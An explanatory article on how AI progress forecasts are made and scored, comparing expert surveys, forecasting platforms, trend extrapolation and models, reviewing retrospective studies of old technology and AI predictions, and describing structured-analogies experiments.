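# Does the accuracy of AI forecasts depend on the method used, and how could the methods be compared?

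## AI forecasts, the methods behind them and how accuracy is scored

AI forecasting means estimating when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, or how likely it is to do so by a given year. People have made such forecasts since AI research began at the Dartmouth conference in the 1950s, where attendees answered a poll about future progress (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, *Forecasting AI Progress*, 2020). Today the forecasts come from questionnaires, websites where anyone can enter a probability, curves fitted to past measurements, and mathematical models of AI development. Governments and research funders consult them when deciding how soon to prepare.

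The forecasts disagree widely, so some ways of making them may be better than others. A forecasting method is the procedure for turning information into a forecast. It is separate from the forecaster and the data, either of which can make a good method look bad. The target is the event or quantity the forecaster tries to predict, together with the rule for deciding whether it has happened.

### Current forecasts side by side

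AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its fourth survey in September 2026. The survey figures below come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Two more forecasts come from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026). Language models drafted the review's text, and the researchers then checked it. One of its two forecasts is from an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The other is from Metaculus, a public forecasting website, and concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI with human-level ability across most kinds of work. The last forecast is from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. The blogger thezvi quotes the group's newest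 estimates in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

| Forecast | Method | Target | Central answer | Date of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, in Portfolio | Expert survey | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042 | December 2024 |
| AI Impacts, in Portfolio | Expert survey | Every occupation is automatable | 50% by 2098 | December 2024 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, in Sarma and colleagues | Expert panel | AI's effect on society by 2040 | Comparable to a "technology of the century" | 2025 |
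| Metaculus, in Sarma and colleagues | Forecasting platform | AGI by the site's own criteria | About 2033 | Early 2026 |
| Eli Lifland of AI Futures, in thezvi | Timeline model plus judgement | An AI that can take over AI research | 2027 | 2026 |

The platform and the model differ from the survey's first answer by 9 and 15 years, respectively. Method shouldn't be credited with all of that difference, because the survey's own two answers are 56 years apart and only the question changed. A platform has to write criteria that someone can check, and Sarma and colleagues expect this to make its dates earlier, because a narrow target is easier to reach than a broad one. Lifland's target is narrower in another way, since an AI that can do all of AI research might not be able to do everything else.

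The forecasts also rest on different conditions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports dates from the previous round of the AI Impacts survey, which hold if science continues undisrupted. The AI Futures Project forecasts what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it. The survey answers are also more than a year older than the platform's figure, and a lot can happen in the field in a year.

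Surveys have used the same term for different milestones. AI Impacts uses "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for its first target, machines that beat human workers at every task. An earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used the term for machines that can carry out most professions as well as a typical human, which is much easier. Sarma and colleagues at one point attach the Müller and Bostrom definition to the AI Impacts dates, which makes it look as though researchers expect the easier milestone in the year they gave for the harder one.

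Sarma and colleagues sort forecast targets into three stages: a capability first exists, products use it, and society measurably changes. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right, because their forecasts concern different stages. But Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines, so differing definitions don't explain all of the disagreement.

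### The methods as procedures

Gruetzemacher and colleagues divide forecasting techniques into statistical ones, which start from measurements, and judgmental ones, which start from what people think. Most AI forecasts combine the two.

The simplest method is unaided judgement, in which one person considers the question and names a date. *My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, is a careful example. It defines AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The post explains its reasons. Measured trends suggest that AI will reach human-level performance around the early end of that range, AI that speeds up AI research could bring AGI sooner than the trends imply, and a shortage of computing power around 2028 could delay it. But no rule connects these reasons to the numbers, and another person could accept them all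 and name a different date, such as 2040. The method needs a forecaster who knows the subject and has learned from the outcomes of earlier forecasts. Sarma and colleagues point out that no expert has been able to do this for AGI.

An expert survey asks many specialists the same questions and pools their answers, usually by taking the median. For its latest round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 e-mail addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. Portfolio reports that 2,052 people replied, about 10%, and that 1,580 remained after the group removed those it had invited by mistake. No respondent sees the whole questionnaire. AI Impacts gave each participant in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* a random subset of the questions. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that some people in the next round estimated when HLMI would arrive, while others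 estimated when labour would be fully automated.

For a survey of AI researchers to work as a forecast, those who answer must resemble those who don't, and everyone must read the question the same way. Building AI systems must also help a person predict when future ones will be developed, which is far from obvious. The first condition is doubtful, because AI Impacts thinks its survey underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues from which it drew its list. A Delphi study is a survey with feedback, in which facilitators collect answers, send round a summary and then ask again. Gruetzemacher and colleagues ran one with 15 experts, 12 of whom finished, but they used it to rank research questions about AI forecasting, not to predict when AI systems would be developed.

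In a forecasting tournament, many people give probabilities on the same precisely worded questions and receive a score once the outcomes are known. In a prediction market, participants instead buy and sell contracts that pay out if the event happens, and the price serves as the group's probability. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel combines features of a tournament and a survey. The institute asks specialists, experienced forecasters and the general public for specific numerical forecasts and then tracks how accurate the forecasts are, according to insider.gr's Greek summary of a *Bloomberg* article.

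All of this depends on resolution, which is when a forecast turns out right or wrong. If a question resolves in twenty years, nobody can learn from its score until then, and traders' money stays locked up. Few people trade on such terms, and with so few traders, one rich participant can move the price. A good record on questions that resolve within months may also not carry over to questions with long lead times (the time between a forecast and its resolution).

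Trend extrapolation starts from a series of measurements. The forecaster picks an indicator, fits a curve, extends it, and reads off when it crosses a chosen level. The standard success story is chess. In 1995 Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the line, which reached the level of world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, the right year. If an indicator doubles every *d* months, the waiting time is

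$$t = d \times \log_2\left(\frac{\text{target level}}{\text{current level}}\right)$$

A current example is the time horizon, a measure from the testing organisation METR. It is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Between 2019 and 2025 the time horizon doubled about every seven months. Going from five hours to a forty-hour working week takes three doublings, which is 21 months at that pace, or 12 months if the doubling time is four months. The forecast therefore depends heavily on which stretch of the data the forecaster uses to set *d*.

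Trend extrapolation works only if the trend continues and the indicator measures the target. Chess met the second condition almost perfectly, because ratings measure the playing strength that Russell and Norvig wanted to predict, and Kasparov's rating was the level a program had to reach. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found no such metric for machine intelligence in general. Anyone who extends a benchmark score towards AGI therefore has to judge which score corresponds to AGI, even if the curve fits the data well.

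Explicit models link several quantities with equations. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" model, for example, projected when affordable computing power would match estimates derived from the human brain, with a median of around 2050. Sarma and colleagues warn that modest changes to the biological estimates shift the projected date by decades.

The AI Futures Project has published a version simple enough to work by hand. Its target is the "automated coder", which AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Let *u* be the factor by which AI speeds up coding at such companies. The model assumes that the excess over 1 doubles at a fixed interval:

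$$u(t) = 1 + (u_0 - 1)\times 2^{t/d}$$

Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, takes the present speed-up *u*₀ to be 2, the speed-up at the target to be 20, and the doubling time of the excess over 1 to be 5 months. The excess must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months. Replacing 2 with 1.04, which he treats as something like a lower bound for today's speed-up, lengthens the wait to about 44 months.

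Kokotajlo bases his figure for the speed-up partly on a survey of Anthropic's employees and partly on another researcher's private estimate, and he lengthened the doubling time in deference to two colleagues. The full model has many more parameters. It estimates the date in three ways, from coding speed-up, time horizons and company revenue, and each author chooses how much weight to give each one. The authors then adjust the result. Brendan Halstead, for example, thought the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%. So a forecast labelled "model" can contain survey answers, an extrapolated trend and a good deal of unaided judgement. Readers can see from the equations which assumption drives the date, which they can't do with a bare opinion. But for the date to be right, the equations must capture what drives progress and the inputs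 must be close to the truth.

In structured analogies, experts list past cases that resemble the one in question and rate how similar each is, and the forecast follows from how those cases turned out. The method needs comparable cases with known outcomes, which is a problem for forecasting AGI. Sarma and colleagues call AGI unprecedented and say historical analogies for it have limited value.

### What "reliable" can mean

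People who call a forecasting method reliable may mean that it is accurate, calibrated or repeatable. An accurate method's forecasts are close to what happens. A calibrated method's stated probabilities match how often events occur, so about 70% of the events it gives a 70% chance happen. A repeatable method gives the same answer when applied again to the same information.

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still be of almost no use. If 60% of the questions in a large set resolve as "yes", a forecaster who answers 60% to every question is perfectly calibrated, but those answers don't separate the events that happen from those that don't. Sarma and colleagues credit Metaculus with strong calibration, citing the site's own track record. That record is some evidence, but it covers only resolved questions, and these include no AGI questions with distant dates.

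Repeatability is easier to test than the other two, since nobody has to wait for the outcome, but a forecaster may not give the same forecast twice. In the LessWrong discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a commenter first placed their views between those of Kokotajlo and Lifland. After looking more closely at the numbers, they were close to Lifland on both main milestones. They attributed the change mostly to thinking more carefully and said their views "aren't that stable on reflection". The shift in Kokotajlo's automated-coder median from late 2029 to mid-2028 does not count as a failed repetition, because it was a response to new evidence.

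Repeatable forecasts can still be inaccurate, because the same bias can affect each one. Kokotajlo was struck that three ways of dating the automated coder gave him nearly the same answer, and he became somewhat more confident. The agreement deserves some weight because he guessed the inputs without working out the dates they implied. But he chose all the inputs himself, and the AI Futures Project concedes that the authors may have leaned unconsciously towards what they already believed.

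### Scoring rules

To score a probability, set the outcome *o* to 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score is the mean squared gap between the stated probabilities *p* and the outcomes over *N* questions:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. A forecaster who answers 0.5 to everything scores 0.25, whatever happens. The logarithmic score looks only at the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually occurred:

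$$\text{Log} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[o_i \ln p_i + (1-o_i)\ln(1-p_i)\right]$$

In this form lower is again better, and answering 0.5 throughout gives ln 2, or about 0.69.

Under both the Brier and logarithmic scores, forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability *q* but states *p*. The Brier score that the forecaster should expect is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The second term does not depend on the stated probability, and the first is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so overstating or understating confidence makes the expected score worse.

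A raw score says little until there is something to compare it with, because some sets of questions are easier than others. Skill is the improvement over a baseline, a simple forecast that takes no insight to produce:

$$\text{Skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{score of the method}}{\text{score of the baseline}}$$

A skill of 0 means the method did as well as the baseline, and a negative value means it did worse. The choice of baseline matters a great deal. For example, an even chance is easy to beat when the question is whether a steadily rising benchmark score will rise again next year, because a forecaster can do it by assuming the trend will continue.

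### Five questions, two methods

Take five questions with the outcomes yes, yes, no, yes, no. Method A stays close to the middle, while method B commits itself.

| Question | Outcome | A's probability | A's squared error | B's probability | B's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.95 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| 3 | No | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
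| 4 | Yes | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| 5 | No | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Mean | | | 0.16 | | 0.1345 |

A's forecasts are on the correct side of 0.5 every time and B's only four times out of five, yet B has the better Brier score. Relative to a baseline that always forecasts 0.5 and so has a Brier score of 0.25, A's skill score is 0.36 and B's is 0.46.

A scores worse because its caution adds to its error on every question. An answer of 0.6 to something that happens misses by 0.4, which is 0.16 when squared. B's one bad miss adds 0.64, as much as four of A's correct answers. B's other four answers add only 0.0325 in total, while A's fifth adds another 0.16. Counting how often each forecaster was on the right side ignores these differences, because it treats 0.6 and 0.95 as the same forecast.

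The logarithmic score also ranks B ahead of A, at 0.40 to 0.51, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. If B's forecast on question 5 had been 0.99 instead of 0.8, its Brier score would have been 0.20, worse than A's but still better than a forecast of 0.5 on every question. Its logarithmic score would have been 0.99, much worse than a forecast of 0.5 on every question. With a forecast of 1, B's logarithmic score would have been infinite, regardless of its other forecasts. Anyone comparing two methods should therefore choose the scoring rule before the outcomes are known.

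None of this shows that B is the better method. If question 4 had gone the other way, B would have scored 0.29 and A 0.20, which would have reversed the ranking and made B worse than a forecast of 0.5 on every question. If A's probabilities were exactly right and the five events were independent, B would be the worse forecaster but would still get the better Brier score about 27% of the time. Calibration is even harder to judge from so small a sample. B gave a probability of 0.9 on two questions and both events happened, which fits a true rate of 0.6 nearly as well as a true rate of 0.9.

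Accuracy is harder to judge for forecasts of AI because their questions are seldom independent. The three probabilities in *My AI Opinions* can be scored as three yes-or-no questions, each asking whether AGI will have arrived by a given year. If AGI by that author's definition arrived in 2030, the outcomes would be no, yes and yes, and the Brier score would be 0.125, half the 0.25 scored by giving 50% to every question. That would look like success on three questions, even though a single arrival date determined all three outcomes.

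## Old technology and AI predictions scored by method

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI yet, but thousands of older technology forecasts have reached their target dates. Researchers have collected them from books and official reports, looked up what happened and compared how well each method did. In the largest of these studies, forecasts based on numerical trends did better than those based on expert opinion. But the forecasters chose their own methods and questions, so a method may look good because people used it on easy questions.

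### The defence studies

The US Department of Defense hired the Tauri Group, an analytics firm that later became Bryce Space and Technology, to measure how accurate past technology forecasts had been, so that it could compare new methods with that record. The firm's first project checked about 300 forecasts. The resulting journal article, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), tested nine attributes: the method, the lead time, the type of prediction, the field of technology, its maturity, its complexity, the type of publication, where the forecast came from and which region it covered. Only the method and the lead time had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and forecasts with short lead times were more accurate than those with long ones.

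Expert opinion produced the most forecasts whose events happened, while quantitative methods came closer on the date. Fye and colleagues conclude that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. If they are right, quantitative methods are better suited to most disputes about AI, which are about dates.

Carie Mullins, one of the article's co-authors, wrote a longer report for the Department of Defense in 2012 to test these results on a larger sample. Her team searched 300 documents from universities, industry and government, according to New Space Economy, a website about the space industry. They found 2,279 forecasts, of which 2,092 were specific enough to check, and judged the accuracy of 1,055. Forecasts based on numerical trends were again more accurate than those based on opinion, and short-term forecasts were again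 more accurate than medium- and long-term ones. Knowing the method helped to explain average success, but the team could not build a model that predicted an individual forecast's accuracy from the attributes they had recorded.

### Long-range forecasts

The follow-up, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), was for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that wanted to know whether the results held for lead times of ten years or more and for subjects besides technology. Open Philanthropy picked the documents for their rigour and relevance, and most dated from the 1960s to the 1980s. Sixteen documents yielded 769 forecasts. Eight forecasts were too vague to use, and the analysts could verify 435 of the rest.

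Even these 435 forecasts needed a good deal of interpretation, for which the analysts used a lexicon first drawn up for the 2012 report. It defined common vague phrases and set rules for awkward cases. If a forecast gave a growth rate for every year of a decade, for instance, they judged it by the last year. They normally looked for two independent sources, and a senior analyst reviewed each verdict. The analysts rated 41% of the verdicts as needing moderate or heavy interpretation. One forecast from 1964 was that the military would have a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament" by 1984. Soldiers had been using the bazooka since 1942, so the analysts assumed they were misreading the forecast. Another 1964 forecast was that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Open Philanthropy cites it as an example of imprecision, and it is hard to say what would have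 proved it wrong.

A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the lead time on either side of the predicted year. With *L* as the lead time in years, the condition is

$$|\text{actual year} - \text{predicted year}| \le 0.3\,L$$

A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 counted as right if the event came between 1997 and 2003. If the forecasters gave a range of years, the analysts used that range instead. A forecast of an event that never happened counted as a failure. The table leaves out two categories with fewer than ten forecasts each. The average error covers only events that happened, since the others have no date.

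| Method | Successes | Success rate | Average error in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 38 of 80 | 48% | 5.4 |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 15 of 37 | 41% | 7.3 |
| Models | 41 of 109 | 38% | 5.0 |
| Gaming and scenarios | 40 of 133 | 30% | 6.7 |
| Expert sourcing | 10 of 61 | 16% | 10.1 |

Quantitative trend analysis beat expert sourcing by a margin that would almost never arise by chance (p = 0.0001), and it also beat scenarios. Its lead over models and qualitative trend analysis was not statistically significant, and models had a slightly smaller average error.

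These significance tests overstate the evidence because they treat every forecast as a separate piece of it. All 37 qualitative trend forecasts come from one NASA document, and all but one of the 61 expert forecasts come from a single RAND study of 1964. Comparing experts with trends is therefore close to comparing one RAND study with three other documents. Of those three, NASA's *Outlook for Space* was right on 68% of its forecasts, a United Nations study of urban and rural population on 43%, and a report by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization on 20%. Without *Outlook for Space*, the success rate for quantitative trend analysis falls to about 37%, the same as for models.

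Mullins's test does not support her further claim that every method did better than an uninformed guess. She estimated that a random guess would succeed 21% of the time and tested whether each method did significantly worse. None did, and she took this to mean that they all did better. Trend analysis, models and scenarios did beat 21% by more than chance would explain. But expert sourcing succeeded 17% of the time once she had removed outliers, and there were too few expert forecasts to show that experts did worse than guessing. The 2012 report found that six of eight methods beat a guess, and that result has the same weakness if the team ran the test in the same direction.

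The 21% baseline is questionable because it rests on the assumption that an event could fall anywhere in a 59-year window, whereas anyone forecasting a country's population knows roughly what it will be in ten years. Where there was a trend, simply extending it would have been a fairer baseline. Open Philanthropy later called the baselines in both the 2013 and 2018 studies unconvincing, and listed this among other obstacles to learning from old forecasts.

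Two of the earlier findings did not reappear in the 2018 data. Lead time made no difference there, with success rates of 34% for ten-year forecasts, 33% for those of 11 to 20 years and 37% for longer ones. This is partly because the success rule allows an error of three years on a ten-year forecast and nine years on a thirty-year one. But Mullins also saw no trend in the errors measured in years, at least among events that happened. Accuracy may fall mostly in the first ten years, which the 2018 study left out.

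The claim that experts are good at predicting whether something will happen held up less well. Mullins could date the predicted event for 52 of the 80 quantitative trend forecasts but only 19 of the 61 expert forecasts. The RAND study may have been a poor example of expert forecasting, but only the earlier technology samples now support the claim.

### The same authors on different subjects

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright had a panel judge the list for *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). Muehlhauser (2017) reports that eight experts independently rated each item from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"), and that an item counted as correct if its average rating was 2 or lower. About 45% of the items met this threshold.

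About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, compared with 50% or less in each of the other eight fields, which included health, aerospace and defence. The same two authors compiled the whole list for one book, so a difference in method is unlikely to explain the gap. Albright asks whether Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, had made computing easier to predict. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but could not explain the difference from their data.

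Wording could partly explain why some predictions were rated better than others. "Pervasive business use of computers", one of the best-rated items, is broad enough that a panel could easily agree it came true. Human hibernation, one of the worst-rated, leaves less room for interpretation because it either happens or doesn't. A good record on computers also doesn't make AGI easy to predict. Kahn and Wiener did well at predicting much wider use of computers and satellites, which already existed in 1967.

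The list is also a rare case in which old forecasts came with something like a probability. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would "probably agree" with 90 to 95% of the items. That statement is ambiguous, but they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations on which they would accept even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds of five to one correspond to a probability of 83%, so Muehlhauser infers that they put the items on the main list above that. They were badly overconfident, since 45% of those items proved correct. He adds that nobody asked other experts in 1967 about the same 100 items, so there is no baseline for judging whether 45% was good for the time.

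### Futurists by style of reasoning

The blogger Dan Luu took well-known futurists from a list on Wikipedia, graded their old predictions and looked at how each person had reasoned. All of them did badly. Patrick Dixon scored 10%, Ray Kurzweil 7% and Michio Kaku 3%, and several others made predictions too vague to grade. Most applied one or two big ideas, such as endless exponential growth, to subjects they knew only superficially. They rarely examined their past mistakes.

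For comparison, Luu added people he remembered as good predictors. The programmer Steve Yegge scored 50%, and the early leadership of Microsoft had, in Luu's view, an uncanny sense of which technologies would matter. These people knew their fields deeply and learned from their errors. Luu admits that choosing them from memory could bias the comparison. The bias is serious because he selected them for having been right, and plenty of people with deep knowledge may have been wrong and left no impression. The economist Bryan Caplan had a perfect score for a different reason. He mostly made very conservative predictions and took the other side of other people's bad bets.

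Kurzweil extrapolates trends, the method that performed best in Mullins's data. In 2001 he predicted that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. He put the current annual gain at "almost a half a year", but Luu puts it at 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. A plot of life expectancy since 1950 would have shown roughly linear or slowing growth. Kurzweil didn't use one, although he recommends plotting such curves. A careful UN projection and a curve chosen to fit a conclusion can both be called trend extrapolation, and a study that sorts forecasts by method will group them together.

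Scorers also disagree. Kurzweil has claimed that 86% of his predictions were right. Luu graded the Wikipedia list that one article had cited to support this figure and found that only 7% were right. That difference is far larger than any gap between methods in Mullins's main results.

### Predictions of human-level AI

Most old predictions of human-level AI have not come due, which makes them much harder to assess. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, began by sorting AI predictions into six methods:

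- causal models, which derive an outcome from the forces that produce it
- non-causal models, which extend a trend such as Moore's law without explaining it
- the outside view, which groups similar cases and expects the new one to follow their pattern
- philosophical arguments
- expert authority
- non-expert authority

The last two categories differ only in who makes the forecast, so the scheme classifies forecasters as well as methods. Kurzweil's forecast of a technological "singularity" combines an outside view, a causal model and Moore's law, and relies largely on his own authority.

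Armstrong and Sotala next asked whether experts should be expected to predict well when AI will arrive. They used a list of conditions for good expert judgement drawn from the work of psychologists including James Shanteau, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein. Experts do well on repetitive tasks in stable, fairly predictable settings, when they can break the problem into parts, analyse it objectively and use decision aids. Above all they need feedback, preferably immediate, which people who forecast AGI don't get. The only condition that AI prediction clearly meets is that people expect some errors.

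The conditions apply to how a person approaches a task as well as to the field. A forecaster can split the question into parts, practise on related questions that resolve soon, or write down criteria and let a model apply them. Armstrong and Sotala cite evidence from other fields that simple models using experts' criteria often outperform the experts themselves. They were surprised that so few AI predictors used any of these methods.

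Predictors who used a model often argued that AI would arrive once computers matched the brain in some respect, such as operations per second. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress by "grind", which takes a predictable amount of work, from progress by insight, whose timing nobody can predict. Extrapolating computing power can predict when AI will arrive only if grind is enough, and the predictors seldom argued that it was.

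The empirical part used a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a timeline for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to one year, using the midpoint of a range or the year to which the predictor gave a 50% chance. If someone had predicted only a partial or a superhuman AI, Armstrong used that date unchanged, so the 95 dates don't all refer to the same level of AI.

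The predicted dates for AI were often fifty years apart. Of the 62 predictions labelled as expert, 21 (34%) put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 labelled as non-expert (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and from past failures, and that experts added nothing on timelines. Their test also contradicted the popular joke that people predict AI will arrive just before they die, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

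The comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) points out that the public spreadsheet had columns for how each person arrived at their date, but none for expertise. Exactly 62 entries were labelled "expert authority", which seems to have covered experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on expert opinion. An AI researcher who used a model would have been counted as a non-expert. Kurzweil, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and three others were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

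They had accidentally compared something closer to a difference in method, since one group of forecasts rested on expert intuition and much of the other on models or arguments. The two groups gave similar dates. Grace's explanation is that whether people mention their reasons on a given occasion is fairly random. Kurzweil, for example, gives about the same date whether or not he brings up hardware trends. If so, the similar dates are weak evidence that method hardly matters. Any classification of forecasts by their published reasons has this problem, because those reasons may have had little to do with the date.

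Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them. The groups are small, but they do differ.

| Group | Expected AI in 10 to 25 years | Expected AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

People who work specifically on AGI expect it soonest, perhaps because optimists are more likely to choose that work. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimates that drawing on an optimistic group makes the median predicted date about two decades earlier. Using public statements instead of surveys makes it earlier still, by less than a decade, since people with short timelines have more reason to announce them. These are rough guesses, but the effects are as large as many of the differences people attribute to method.

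The resemblance between later predictions and past failures doesn't show that the later ones are wrong. Someone who said "twenty years" in 2010 gave the same lead time as someone who said it in 1960, but had fifty more years of research to go on. AI Impacts treats the similarity as a weak sign that predictors were not responding to new evidence. A prediction made in 2012 with a lead time of 16 to 25 years gives a date between 2028 and 2037, a range that includes the current Metaculus forecast of about 2033. Because predictions disagree widely, many individual dates must be wrong, but the middle of the distribution could still be informative.

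Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh later examined five famous AI predictions in depth, from the plans for the Dartmouth conference to Kurzweil's forecasts. They concluded that experts are generally overconfident and that models are better than expert judgement. Five cases chosen because they were famous can illustrate that view, but they are too few and too unusual to measure how much better models are. Two of them, the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room argument and Steve Omohundro's paper on the drives of AI systems, are not predictions of a date.

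### Better methods or easier questions

People extrapolate a trend when they have a series of measurements. They turn to experts when they don't, which is often because the thing in question doesn't exist yet. Trends would then have the better record even if the method itself made no difference. Suppose that any method gets half of the easy questions right and a fifth of the hard ones, and that forecasters mostly use trends on the easy ones:

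| | Easy questions right | Hard questions right | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trends | 40 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 44% |
| Experts | 10 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 26% |

Trends lead by 18 percentage points even though the two methods are equally good on every type of question. The gap in Mullins's 2018 data is 32 points, so to explain all of it, the types of question each method was used on would have to differ more than they do here. They may well have differed that much. The UN's trend analysts projected urban and rural populations, which change slowly and which governments count. The RAND experts named dates for inventions such as general immunization against bacterial and viral diseases.

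The effects of subject and method are also hard to separate in forecasts of the economy. These had the lowest success rate of any subject in the 2018 study, 18%, and 53% of them came from scenarios, while only 10% came from quantitative trends. The low rate could be because the economy is hard to predict or because scenarios are a poor way to predict it. Mullins says it would take a larger sample to tell.

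Researchers could fix some of these problems by comparing methods within one subject, counting each document once instead of counting every forecast in it, and scoring each method against a simple trend baseline. But comparing within a subject requires several methods to have covered it, and only about nine of the economic forecasts used quantitative trends. Mullins tried to separate the influences with a regression, but accepted a model only if it explained at least 80% of the variation in accuracy, and none did. A factor could matter a good deal and still explain far less than 80% of the variation.

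A reanalysis cannot adjust for unrecorded factors, such as how hard a question looked at the time or why the forecaster chose a method. Mullins's team also could not verify 43% of the usable forecasts in 2018 and about half in 2012. If trend forecasts are easier to check because they concern published statistics, the sample will favour those with good data. In some fields, the bias could instead work against elaborate models, if people build them only for problems that everyone else has failed to solve.

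For AI, the record of trend methods is most relevant to forecasts of things people already measure, such as benchmark scores or computing power. It is much less relevant to forecasts of AGI, for which Gruetzemacher and colleagues found no adequate metric. To find out whether the method itself affects accuracy, researchers have to assign methods to forecasters who all answer the same questions.

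## Experiments that assign forecasting methods, including structured analogies

If researchers assign the methods at random, the groups should be alike on average in knowledge, effort and anything else that affects accuracy. If one group then does better on the same questions, the cause is either its method or luck. Adding people reduces the role of luck only up to a point, because everyone who answers a question faces the same outcome. With a hundred people forecasting five events, researchers can learn a lot about how the methods did on those events but very little about how they would do on others.

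Even a planned comparison can go wrong. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, compared game theory, role playing and unaided judgement as ways of predicting how real conflicts would end. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, thought the study good on the whole but found biases in its design that favoured game theory. Its gain over unaided judgement may therefore have been illusory, while role playing probably beat it by more than the 44% reduction in errors that Green measured. (This is J. Scott Armstrong, not the Armstrong who studied AI predictions with Sotala.)

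### How structured analogies work

People already use analogies to forecast, but Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, suspected that most look for one that supports their view and then stop. They retell a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman about a team he worked with to design a school curriculum. The members guessed that they would finish their proposal in 18 to 30 months, but the project took eight years. After they guessed, Kahneman asked one of them about similar projects, and the man recalled that about 40% of the teams had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years.

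The procedure makes everyone do what Kahneman asked of his colleague. It has five steps:

1. An administrator writes a short, accurate description of the target and, where possible, a list of outcomes to choose from. Advice should come from unbiased experts or from experts with opposing biases.
2. The administrator recruits people who are likely to know of similar situations, preferably at least five.
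3. Each expert describes as many analogies as possible, without yet considering how similar they are.
4. The expert lists similarities and differences, rates each analogy from 0 (no similarity) to 10 (high similarity), and picks the outcome on the list that is closest to what happened in that case.
5. The administrator derives the forecast using a rule chosen in advance. Green and Armstrong used the outcome of whichever analogy the expert had rated most similar.

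For instance, one expert listed three events as analogies for a hostile takeover bid for a telecommunications company: a bank takeover (rated 8), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of two facilities (3). The bank takeover had ended most like option C, in which the bid succeeds at about the original price, so C became the forecast. The experts don't make the final forecast because Green and Armstrong believed that experts hold useful information but are bad at combining it.

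### The experiment on conflicts

Green and Armstrong tested the method on eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a quarrel between two countries over a dam, and a sit-in by artists at a gallery. They disguised conflicts that were already over and excluded eight responses from experts who recognised them. Each conflict had between three and six possible outcomes. The percentages below are averages across the eight conflicts.

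| Forecasts | Number | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | | 28% |
| Unaided judgement | 106 | 32% |
| Structured analogies, all | 97 | 46% |
| Structured analogies, one analogy | 53 | 38% |
| Structured analogies, two or more | 44 | 56% |
| Two or more, with direct experience of the closest | 23 | 60% |

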